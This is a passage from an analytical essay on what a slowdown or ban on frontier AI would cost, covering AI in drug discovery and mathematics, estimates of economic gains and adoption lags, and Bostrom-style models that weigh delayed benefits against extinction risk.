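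So far AI has mainly sped up the stages of drug development before human trials. In a presentation, Schrödinger says that chemists who design molecules by hand make and test about 5,000 of them over four to six years, and that its software cuts this to fewer than 1,000 over one and a half to three years. Insilico's researchers report in Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF* that AI has shortened the time they need to go from starting a project to having a candidate molecule.

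Both companies sell this technology or depend on it, so their figures may be flattering. Keiper, the chief executive of Nimbus, recalls that the company originally planned to spend $10 million and have five candidate drugs in two years. It took $50 million and five years to get one, though he thinks the company learned a great deal on the way.

| Step | What AI has changed | What still takes time |
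|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target in the body | AI picked the target for rentosertib | Showing that acting on the target helps patients |
| Designing a molecule | Chemists make fewer molecules, and may save a few years | Making the best ones and testing them in the laboratory |
| Testing it in people | Little so far | Recruiting volunteers and waiting to see what happens to them |
| Getting approval | Perhaps quicker paperwork | The regulator's review |

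Zasocitinib had succeeded in a mid-sized trial by December 2022, and the FDA's decision is due more than four years later. In between, Takeda had to recruit 1,801 people for its two main trials and treat them for 52 weeks in one and up to 60 weeks in the other. Better software can't shorten a year of treatment. The same is true of testing AI itself. The Swedish mammography trial finished recruiting in December 2022, but its final results appeared only in January 2026, because the researchers had to wait for missed cancers to become apparent. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that a trial able to detect modest differences in rare outcomes such as hospital admissions and deaths would need more than 100,000 patients, over ten times as many as they had.

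Slower AI progress could significantly delay new drugs, even though trials take most of the development time. If chemists could design a drug in two years with a new model or five years without it, and trials and review took another seven, patients would get the drug after nine years with the model or twelve without it. If the model arrived a year late, patients would wait the full extra year, despite the long trials. However late it arrived, they would wait at most three extra years, because chemists could design the drug without it.

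If no one could find the drug without the new model, there would be no such limit, and a ten-year delay would make patients wait ten more years. The harm to patients therefore depends greatly on whether AI finds drugs that people would never have found or finds ordinary drugs sooner. Zasocitinib looks like the second kind, since several companies were already working on drugs that block TYK2. Rentosertib might be the first kind, because AI chose a target that was new for the disease.

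AI could also help by choosing drugs that are more likely to work. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, often because they don't help patients. Raising the success rate from 10% to 20% would double the number of new medicines from the same number of trials. This is probably the strongest version of Castro's argument for drugs, because it would produce more of them even though AI can't shorten some steps in their development. A far more capable AI might even predict a drug's effects well enough to replace some trials. But it would take many completed trials to show that AI had raised the success rate, and two promising drugs are far too few.

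### Protein structures and the Riemann hypothesis

AI has gone further in some scientific work that doesn't have to wait for patients. One of its best-known achievements came from a narrow system, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which only predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as an experiment would. DeepMind later published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of its scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Schrödinger counts AlphaFold's predictions among the advances that make it easier to design drugs to fit their targets.

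AlphaFold's task, predicting protein structures, was unusually well suited to machine learning. Biologists had spent decades collecting more than 100,000 structures, which gave the software correct answers to learn from, and they could check any new prediction against an experiment. Detecting cancer in mammograms is similar, because hospitals have large archives of images and know which of the women turned out to have cancer.

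There is no archive of correct answers for a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and here general models have done the most impressive work. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function that begins as a simple sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, the real part of *s* is exactly ½ at all the other points where the function is zero. The hypothesis matters because those points control how the prime numbers are distributed. If it is true, a standard formula for the number of primes below *x* is never wrong by much more than the square root of *x*.

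On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI reported. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, but said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, and a 76,000-line version was available five days after the first release.

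Claude is a general model that companies also use to write software and answer customers' questions. OpenAI's models produced new mathematics in 2026 too. In September, according to Live Science, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. There is a dispute over who deserves credit for the method. In October OpenAI posted solutions to or progress on 372 other problems, roughly one in eleven of the 4,000 or so its model had received, mostly with a single prompt each.

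Competition mathematics allows a fairly direct comparison between narrow and general systems. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two DeepMind systems built for mathematics solved four of the six problems, though some solutions took days of computing. A year later, a version of Gemini, DeepMind's general model, overtook them by solving five of six within the human contestants' time limit. This doesn't prove that general models are inherently better, because the problems were different and AI had improved for another year.

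The Riemann proof has had modest practical value so far. Mathematicians had already proved many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…", and those results now hold without that condition. For example, the proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis, which guarantees that a fast test for prime numbers from the 1970s never makes a mistake. However, programmers were already using a variant with a negligible chance of error. The proof is stronger evidence of general models' abilities than of any benefits they have already brought the public. A model that can settle a question mathematicians had failed to answer for 167 years might also be able to settle long-standing questions in biology or medicine.

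That step is plausible but uncertain. A mathematician can find out whether a proof works by running a program, and Lean's community needed only a day. Biologists have to grow cells, and doctors have to wait to see how patients respond. AI systems learn faster when they can check their attempts cheaply, so rapid progress in mathematics doesn't guarantee the same in fields where checks are slow and expensive.

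The proof also gives an idea of what would have been lost in a slowdown. If AI had advanced at half speed from October 2025, when campaigners published the Statement on Superintelligence, the models of November 2026 would have arrived around December 2027, and the proof would presumably have come about thirteen months later. That delay is a small loss for a theorem, but it could matter much more for a cure, because people die while waiting for one.

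### How far narrow tools can replace general ones

Supporters of a ban often reply to Castro that narrow tools can deliver the benefits, and they are right about some of the clearest ones. Narrow AI reads mammograms and predicts protein structures, and specialised software designed both of the drugs above. In each case the developers had a well-defined task, a lot of relevant data and a clear way to tell a good answer from a bad one. If a law stopped general AI, companies could keep building such tools for many other diseases.

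The reply works less well for tasks that draw on many kinds of knowledge at once. Assessing a patient with a rare heart disease means combining several scans and test results with knowledge of genetics and treatment. AMIE could help with this because it was built on a general model, though it still needed some adapting. O'Sullivan and colleagues contrast its results with earlier studies in which unspecialised language models did worse, but the comparison is rough because those studies used different models and tasks. To adapt the system, AMIE's developers needed specialists' feedback on only nine cases, a search tool, and a step in which the system criticised its own answers. That is little enough work for other branches of medicine to try with existing models.

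This suggests a compromise between narrow tools and ever stronger general ones. During a slowdown, researchers could adapt current models to particular fields and teach people to use them. The evidence from Kenya suggests there is a lot of room for such teaching. Researchers would probably gain a good deal, but they would still give up whatever requires a stronger model, and nobody could have known in 2024 that the Riemann hypothesis was out of reach for that year's models but not for those of 2026.

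A ban that left narrow tools alone could still slow their development, because they depend partly on general AI. AlphaFold 2 made heavy use of attention, the central mechanism of the Transformer, which researchers had developed for translating languages. The ban on algorithms research that Yudkowsky and Soares want could have prevented AlphaFold 2, unless the law had exempted such work. The people who build narrow tools also increasingly use general models to write their code, so slower progress on coding agents would somewhat slow progress on narrow tools.

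Narrow tools can also be harmful. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, set their drug-design software to look for poisonous molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence partly by its breadth, which a chemistry tool lacks, but one of their bill's precursor traits is giving "uplift" to the design of chemical and biological weapons. A court could decide that a good enough drug-design tool has that trait. The risk of such a ruling would be even greater for a narrow model that proposes new viruses for use in vaccines. Anyone who expects narrow AI to replace the lost benefits should therefore want the law to define clearly which of these tools people may build.

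## Economic gains and the lag between new models and their use

Most of the work people might hand over to AI is outside medicine and mathematics, such as writing code, answering customers, keeping accounts and drafting reports. A slowdown would delay whatever better models could add to this work. The economic loss from that delay depends on how much AI raises output across the economy and how long businesses take to start using a new model.

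### Adding up the savings

Economists often start from a result called Hulten's theorem. If a country spends 10% of its income on something that becomes 5% cheaper to produce, the country is about 0.5% richer. For AI, the calculation has three factors:

gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × cost saving per task × labour's share of costs

The last factor is there because AI saves workers' time, and wages are only part of what a task costs.

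Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize, used this method in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He assumed that AI could affect about a fifth of tasks, that companies would find it profitable in 23% of those within ten years, and that it would cut labour costs there by 27%. If labour makes up 57% of costs, the gain is:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7%

His published estimate was slightly lower, at no more than 0.66% over the decade. An economy can gain that much from ordinary productivity growth in about a year.

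*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses the same formula and gets a result about thirty times as large. In experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, each year of progress in frontier models went with an 8% cut in the time a task took. The ten-year projection from these experiments is a 175.1% rise in productivity, applied to every task that AI could affect:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 19.9%

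(The two 19.9% figures match by coincidence.) This is too high, because the middle number is a rise in output per hour, while the formula takes a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. Someone who does 2.75 times as much in an hour needs 36% of the time for each task, a saving of 64%, which gives a gain of about 7%. But Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes. If people kept spending the same share of their money on these tasks as they became cheaper, the gain would be about 12%.

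Even 7% is ten times Acemoglu's figure. Wider use of AI explains a factor of about four, and larger savings explain a little over two. Acemoglu took his 23% from a study of computer vision, which often needs a purpose-built system for each job. A general language model needs much less setup, so 23% is probably too low for today's AI.

The 8% figure also allows a rough estimate of the cost of delay. If everyone who could use AI already used the newest model, a year of model progress would be worth 0.08 × 0.199 × 0.57, or 0.9% of output. In an economy the size of America's, that is about $300 billion for each year the improvement is delayed. The true cost would be much lower today, because most businesses don't use the newest model, or any model.

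### When AI does research

Both estimates treat AI as a cheaper way to do work that people already do. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this leaves out the most important channel, AI's effect on research. It argues that even a mild change, in which more fields make advances using deep learning, could double productivity growth. If productivity grew by 2% a year instead of 1%, it would be 10% higher after ten years than it would have been otherwise, and 34% higher after thirty.

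Growth models that include research can produce much bigger numbers. In a standard one, productivity eventually grows at *r* times the growth rate of research effort, where *r* is the same kind of ratio that Davidson uses for algorithms. If *r* is a third and the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, productivity grows by 1% a year. Countries can't expand their supply of good scientists much faster than 3% a year. But *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models AI as "artificial labour", which does a worker's job but which its owners can accumulate by investing, as they do with machines. If AI researchers were like this and research effort grew by 30% a year, productivity would grow by 10% a year under the same rule, and the richer economy could pay for still more AI researchers.

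Acemoglu's calculation assumes that AI does not change the rate of discovery. Models that predict explosive growth require AI to do almost every step of research, because a few steps that still depend on people or slow experiments can hold up the rest. The year-long drug trials that AI can't shorten are one example. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites theoretical work by Aghion, Jones and others showing that even fully automating some tasks gives only a limited gain if those tasks and the human ones depend on each other.

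METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is some evidence that AI can speed up research. It is weak evidence about chemistry or farming, where experiments are slower. If AI can speed up research a lot, a slowdown would mean giving up larger economic gains, but continued progress would also be more dangerous, because the same ability would let AI improve itself.

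### What users have gained so far

A quarter of American business establishments now use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). More than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. The overall share has grown quickly from last winter, when *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, put it at 18%, or 32% when larger employers count for more. Comparisons with earlier years are harder because the survey asked only about AI used to produce goods or services until November 2025. By that narrower definition, the share rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% by September 2025, according to Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group.

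Workers often adopt AI before their employers do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of people in one survey used generative AI for work in November 2025, when fewer than a fifth of firms said they used AI.

These gains are slow to reach company accounts. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey report based on a survey of 1,719 people in May and June, found that 80% of those who used AI at work thought it had made them more productive (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier, although the share of organisations expanding AI across the business had risen from 38% to 44%. Profit is an imperfect measure, since competition may force companies to pass their savings on to customers. Still, if AI were already transforming most businesses,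 the share reporting a profit gain would probably have risen.

Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports that output per worker is rising fast in a few American industries that use AI heavily. For the economy as a whole, the most visible effect so far is construction. Lichtenberg reports that American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP. A slowdown might reduce that spending, but builders and electricians can work on other things, so the lasting loss would be whatever people could have done with the computers.

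Programmers have used AI more than almost anyone, and they leave detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests (packages of proposed changes to a program) a month before the announcement and 44.3 in April 2026, ten months later. The changes also got larger, and developers did not have to reverse a bigger share of them.

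Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older code, where the rise could have been due to chance. Much of the world's software is old. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so He and colleagues consider their result closer to an upper limit than an average.

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. They compared people who had adopted AI tools with similar people a year earlier. Developers who had all the tools, including agents that work on their own, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits, or saved sets of changes. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and put out 1.3 times as many releases, the finished versions other people can install. More new apps appeared in three of the four large app marketplaces,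 but people didn't use new apps more in any of them.

The explanation in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* is that people still have to review code, combine it with other code and decide when to release it. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and this human effort at 0.25, which means that more of one makes up very poorly for a lack of the other. A simplified version has two equally important stages, code (*A*) and everything people do with it afterwards (*H*):

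output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *A* and *H* both start at 1, output is 1. Raising *A* to 2.8 raises output to 1.24, and even an infinite amount of code would raise it only to 1.26. If *A* were 2.8 and AI also doubled what people got done in the later stages, output would reach 2.27. A new model that only writes code faster is therefore worth little now, but one that people could trust with the later stages might be worth a lot.

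Existing AI has begun to take over some of those stages. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. Code quality did not obviously decline, though the records could not show whether the code would be harder to maintain later.

### What a freeze would leave

If every laboratory stopped frontier work today and businesses could keep their current models, the three-quarters of establishments that don't use AI could still start, and the others could use it for more. A rough calculation indicates how large these unused gains are. Suppose businesses now use AI for a quarter of the tasks it could help with, and this share rises by five percentage points a year. Suppose also that current models save 27% of labour costs, as Acemoglu estimates, and that each further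 year of normal progress cuts the remaining time by 8%.

| Years from now | Share of suitable tasks done with AI | Gain in output, models frozen | Gain, progress at half speed | Gain, progress at normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 50% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 75% | 2.3% | 4.4% | 5.8% |

If models are frozen, the economic gain from AI still triples in ten years, but it ends up at two-fifths of what it would be under normal progress. If progress continues at half speed, the gain ends up at about three-quarters of what it would be under normal progress. In both cases, the loss is fairly small in the early years.

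Some of these inputs are doubtful. The 27% comes from early experiments, and current models probably save more, which would make a freeze look better. But a business that uses AI may use it for a single task, so a quarter is too high a starting point. The calculation also leaves out research, where the losses from a freeze could be far larger. Its most disputed assumption is that adoption continues at the same pace whether or not models improve.

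Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case that adoption is slow for reasons better models won't fix. They argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the benefits of AI come when people deploy it rather than when a laboratory develops it. Somebody has to turn a model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change their rules and structures around it. Each step can only happen so fast. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are widely known.

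Nearly a year after OpenAI first released models that reason at length before answering, hardly anyone was using them. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing automatically between a quick answer and a long one. The ability was already available, and a more convenient product was enough to get people to use it.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, existing models will keep producing gains for years, and a slowdown would cost the economy much less than Castro fears. But because the effects of AI arrive slowly, they also see less reason to worry about how fast laboratories develop it, and they think people can control advanced AI without any scientific breakthrough. They add that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so someone can accept one and reject the other. A supporter of a ban can consistently accept the economic argument and reject the safety argument, because diffusion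 might be slow in hospitals and insurance offices but very fast inside an AI company that uses its own models for research.

The two studies of programmers differ on whether gains would keep growing without new models. At the company with the doubling target, developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI, then kept rising as they used it more. Relative to colleagues who had not adopted AI, their output was 1.5 times its previous level after three months and twice its previous level after nine. If practice caused this growth, it could continue during a freeze. But Anthropic released three stronger models in the same period, and He and colleagues could not separate the models' effects from the effect of practice.

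Demirer and colleagues come closer to separating the effect of better models from that of practice by looking at people who adopted a tool within three weeks of its release. Among early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gain fell and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were the company's best models. It rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. The gain also didn't grow for developers who adopted GitHub's autocomplete tool in 2022, when its underlying model stayed the same for months. These results suggest that better models matter more than practice.

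The autocomplete result is weak evidence about agents, because accepting a suggested line of code takes little learning. Both groups also had only months with a fixed model. Companies may need years to reorganise, as they did with computers, which raised productivity only once firms had changed how they worked. For individual programmers, though, the evidence favours new models, which is a problem for anyone who expects a freeze to do almost no economic harm.

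### Work that waits for reliability

A small rise in reliability can make a task suitable for AI. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without error only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it will succeed 90% of the time. A business might reasonably refuse to use the first agent but hand the whole job to the second. If progress stopped at the first agent, the business would gain nothing on tasks like this, however long it had to adapt.

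Narayanan accepts that there is a lag between new models and their use. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Cotra, he recalled that people expected agents to be booking travel within a week of GPT-4's release because they thought only capability mattered. Unreliability, cost, trouble with context and hidden instructions planted by attackers got in the way. He thought agents did better at writing research reports than at shopping because a mistake in a report does less harm.

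Cotra and Narayanan disagree about how the gap will close. Narayanan expects AI to learn to handle unusual cases mainly by doing real tasks in real organisations, which takes time. Cotra suspects that one or two general abilities are missing, such as noticing one's own mistakes and learning from few examples. Once a model has them, it might become reliable at many tasks at once without years of practice at each. On her view, the next few generations of models could bring many uses that existing models never will.

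Narayanan's view does not quite imply that a freeze would sacrifice little economic gain, either. He said in the same conversation that he had seen nothing to suggest that extra computing alone could make the agents of the time reliable. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* interprets his essay with Kapoor to mean that current models and applications aren't yet ready to have a dramatic impact. If models have to learn on the job, they need continued training, which a law that froze models completely would also stop. A law that let companies keep adapting existing models to particular jobs would preserve much more of the gain.

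Coding agents have improved a lot since that conversation. By April 2026, about 90% of the pull requests at the company in He and colleagues' study were labeled as written by AI. That is a large change in one year, and it happened in a field where a developer can test a program and undo a bad change in minutes. An agent that files a tax return or orders parts for a factory gets less feedback, and its mistakes are harder to undo.

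### Evidence that would decide between them

Companies could test this directly by randomly giving some teams a fixed model for two years and others each new release, with the same training and support. If the teams with the old model kept improving and stayed close behind, most of the gain would come from adoption, and a freeze would sacrifice fairly little of it. If they levelled off after a few months, most of it would come from new models. Random assignment is important. When He and colleagues added an imaginary August 2025 model release to their analysis, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, because everyone was using AI more each month.

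It would also help to know why businesses give up on AI for a particular job. If the model made mistakes, researchers could give the same job to a newer model and change nothing else. A newer model would not help if the obstacle was a missing database, a licensing rule or a manager who didn't want to reorganise the office. A few thousand abandoned projects, sorted by the reason they were abandoned, would be far more informative than the share of firms that give a particular survey answer.

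Cotra proposed another test, which Narayanan said would be "super convincing". A small team would try to build an agent that does something like wedding planning reliably, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell because it checks everything three times. If this worked with an existing model, unreliability would mostly be a matter of cost and engineering, and people could keep reducing it during a freeze. Kapoor, Narayanan and others have since proposed measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). Such measurements could show whether each new model becomes more reliable at jobs it has never practised, as Cotra expects, or only at jobs where companies already use agents.

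## Weighing the cost of delay against the risk of catastrophe

Delaying AI progress by a year also delays every later benefit by a year. Suppose better AI would prevent 300,000 deaths next year, 600,000 the year after, and so on, until the figure levelled off at 6 million in the twentieth year. If this all began a year later, AI would prevent 300,000 fewer deaths in each of those twenty years, or 6 million fewer in total. A one-year delay therefore loses a year of the benefit at its eventual level, even if AI does little for anyone today. Slow adoption spreads the loss over more years without necessarily making it smaller. The loss would shrink if something else, such as ordinary medical research, produced the same benefits in the meantime.

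About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. That is roughly 60 million a year out of 8.2 billion people. If AI would eventually prevent a fraction *f* of all deaths, a year's delay costs *f* × 60 million lives. A delay that also lowers the chance of extinction saves that share of 8.2 billion lives on average. The two are equal when the chance of extinction falls by

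*f* × 60 million / 8.2 billion = *f* × 0.73%

| Deaths AI would eventually prevent | Lives lost in a one-year delay | Fall in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 60 million | 0.73 percentage points |
| One in ten | 6 million | 0.07 points |
| One in a hundred | 600,000 | 0.007 points |

Preventing every death would take superintelligence, since most people die of old age and the diseases that come with it. A ban deliberately withholds that benefit, so the 0.73 points count as a loss from the ban itself. Through spillover, we lose only the benefits of near-frontier AI, which are probably closer to the lower rows. Even one death in ten is a guess, because none of the medical trials so far has shown a fall in deaths.

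The safety benefit of spillover would also be smaller. A ban that worked would already have removed most of the risk from superintelligence, so spillover could reduce only what was left, such as the chance that a developer crosses the line by accident. A year of spillover that lowered the risk by 0.05 percentage points, a twentieth of McAleese's guess for a year of alignment research, would be worth the delay if near-frontier AI would prevent one death in a hundred, but not if it would prevent one in ten.

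Counting years of life instead of lives makes spillover appear less harmful. Bostrom puts the average person's remaining life at 40 years. People saved by better medicine tend to be older and might live another 20. On those figures, the break-even point for one death in ten halves to about 0.04 percentage points. The figure for superintelligence doesn't fall, because if ageing ended, an 80-year-old would have as many years to gain as a child.

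### Counting future generations

These calculations count only people alive now. In a 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom also counted everyone who might live later if humanity spread to other stars. On this view, each year of delay loses an enormous number of lives, because the stars burn fuel that could have supported them. But extinction would lose all of those lives, while even a long delay would lose only a small share, because the stars will last for billions of years. If a civilisation could flourish for a billion years, starting 10 million years late would lose 1% of that time, which is equivalent to a one percentage point increase in the risk of losing everything. Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

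By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay is as bad as a millionth of a percentage point of existential risk. Someone who accepts this reasoning should welcome spillover if it lowers existential risk even slightly, and oppose it if it raises the risk even slightly, for example by frightening away safety researchers. The medicines lost to the delay would hardly matter. The argument therefore removes the worry about delay but makes the ratio test even more important.

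The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that Bostrom's conclusion depends on several doubtful assumptions: that two galaxies full of people are twice as good as one, that it would be no great loss if other people replaced everyone now alive, that a benefit counts the same whenever it comes, and that a civilisation that starts a million years late is as valuable as one that starts now. Barnett finds the last assumption especially weak. If human values are so fragile that people might fail to pass them on to AI, he says, a million years of cultural change could lose them too.

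This is a good objection to a delay of a million years, but human values are unlikely to change that much over ten years. The objection about replacing people is harder to avoid, because many people think a death today is a worse loss than the absence of someone who might have lived in a distant galaxy.

### The choice between now and never

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which judges an outcome by its effects on particular people, in this case those now alive and not future generations. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because people who never play are safe, whereas everyone now alive will die within decades if nothing changes.

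His simplest model offers two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, people live another 40 years on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

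(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below 97%.

Bostrom told one reader that calling this an acceptable level of risk could be highly misleading, since the model shows only that life expectancy goes up. In the discussion under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he also said he had picked the figure of 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily. The model leaves out fairness, the possibility that a thousandth year of life is worth less than a fiftieth, and the option of launching later.

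The highest risk worth taking also depends almost entirely on how many years of life the AI would add. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. For near-frontier AI that added a single year, it would be 2.4% (1 − 40/41). The 97% figure is therefore almost no use for estimating the losses from spillover.

### The best time to launch

The next model allows waiting. Safety work reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying of other causes. Write *p* for the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, *r* for the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ for the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best wait, in years, is

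*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5% and *m*₁ at 0.07%. If the risk is 20% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, *r* is 0.105 and the best wait is eight months. The best wait is under a year because a full year's delay lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points, while 2.5% of the population dies in that time.

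Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. This is how long it would be best to wait if safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year:

| What the model includes | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| Later years count less, by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| Life is also twice as good after the launch | No wait | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
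| Extra years are also worth less as they add up | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

Discounting matters because most of the extra life would come centuries from now. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life count for only about 33, and 40 years count for 18. The longer life then counts for less than twice as much as the shorter one, rather than 35 times as much, and the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe in the now-or-never model drops from 97% to 44%. A better quality of life after the launch increases the loss from waiting and makes the best launch date earlier. However, even an infinitely good future wouldn't always justify an immediate launch, because people who wait may have a better chance of reaching it.

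The best launch date is earlier when safety work is either very fast or very slow. In the version that counts only years of life, with a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years if safety work removes 10% of the risk each year. If it removes 90%, the best wait is less than two years, because most of the risk is soon gone. If it removes only 1%, waiting achieves so little that it is best to launch immediately. On this view, a slowdown that severely slowed safety research would therefore gain far too little safety to justify the delay. Even after the waits in the table's bottom row, the launch has about a one in five chance of killing everyone.

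The results also depend on a death rate that is much too high for short waits. Bostrom gets 2.5% by dividing one by the average 40 years people have left. But most people alive today are young or middle-aged, and only about 0.73% of the population dies each year. With that rate in his formula, the best wait at a starting risk of 20% rises from eight months to nearly twelve years. The correct figure would be lower, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it would still be close to ten years. Correcting the death rate greatly weakens the case for hurrying, though it doesn't affect the now-or-never model, which uses only average lifespans.

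The best wait is longer still for someone who cares mainly about the survival of humanity. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger of deploying superintelligence against the protection it would give from other existential threats, such as biological and nuclear weapons. He ignores individual deaths during the wait and counts only the chance that one of those threats ends humanity first. It is best to deploy once another year of safety work would reduce the deployment risk by no more than that year's background risk. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, the figure Carlsmith used, and the other numbers stay the same, the best wait is about 29 years, and the risk at launch is just under 1%.

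People alive today also have different interests. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch, because they are less likely to survive a long wait or have less to lose. A government that gives priority to the worst off would therefore favor an earlier date. Delaying medical uses of near-frontier AI raises the same conflict on a smaller scale. A patient with a year to live might benefit greatly from a better drug-design model next year, but wouldn't live to benefit from a safer superintelligence in 2045.

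### Moving fast and then pausing

The models so far apply to a superintelligence that is ready to launch. Nobody can build one yet, so Bostrom separates the time until developers have a deployable system from any pause before they deploy it widely. He expects safety work to go much faster once researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them.

In his scenarios, safety work cuts the risk by 5% or 10% a year before the system exists. Once it exists, the rate jumps to 70% a year for about four months, then falls to 25% for a year. It returns to roughly the original rate for five more years, then drops to 2% a year. The first sixteen months of work with the finished system cut the risk almost in half, while sixteen months of earlier work at the 5% rate would cut it by 6%.

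Suppose superintelligence is five years away, the risk of catastrophe starts at 20%, and early safety work removes 5% of that risk each year. If the five-year timeline is fixed, the best plan is to pause for about nine months at the end. If developers can go faster, the best plan is to build the system immediately and then pause for sixteen months, a policy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The risk at launch is about the same, 9% with the slow approach and 10% with the fast one, but the fast approach launches about four and a half years sooner.

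Bostrom's view is nearly the opposite of what supporters of spillover want. Fear of the law would slow progress toward AGI, a stage when he thinks extra time adds little safety. If he is right about how quickly safety improves at each stage, a slowdown now would use up people's patience with delay, which would be better saved for the final stage.

But he gives no data for the rates, and the example also uses the 2.5% death rate. Amodei's claim that current models are a gold mine for alignment research gives some support to the idea that researchers learn more from stronger systems, but it doesn't support any particular rate. The plan also requires developers to stop when they are most tempted to continue. Bostrom favours a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead over its competitors, which needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he admits that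 it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months, so a sixteen-month pause would be too long without an agreement.

In these models, almost all the harm from going slowly comes from getting superintelligence late. Under a permanent ban such as the Act, nobody gets superintelligence, so spillover can't postpone it and puts only the near-frontier benefits at risk. Under a ban that ends when superintelligence is safe, as in the Statement, the effect of spillover depends on whether safety research or capability work takes longer. If safety research takes fifteen years and capability work takes six, spillover that doubles the capability work to twelve years doesn't delay superintelligence. If safety research takes only eight years, the same doubling moves the launch from year eight to year twelve. By the break-even calculation, that four-year delay would have to lower the risk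 of extinction by about 3 percentage points to be worthwhile.

Medicine developed with near-frontier AI could also make a long ban easier to bear. Bostrom says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safe launch, because most people now alive could expect to see it. He thinks near-superintelligent AI is unlikely to reduce deaths quickly, because trials take a long time. It could increase deaths sooner, for example by helping people make biological weapons. But if general models did speed up research on ageing, a supporter of a long ban would have a strong reason to keep the ban from slowing that research as a side effect.

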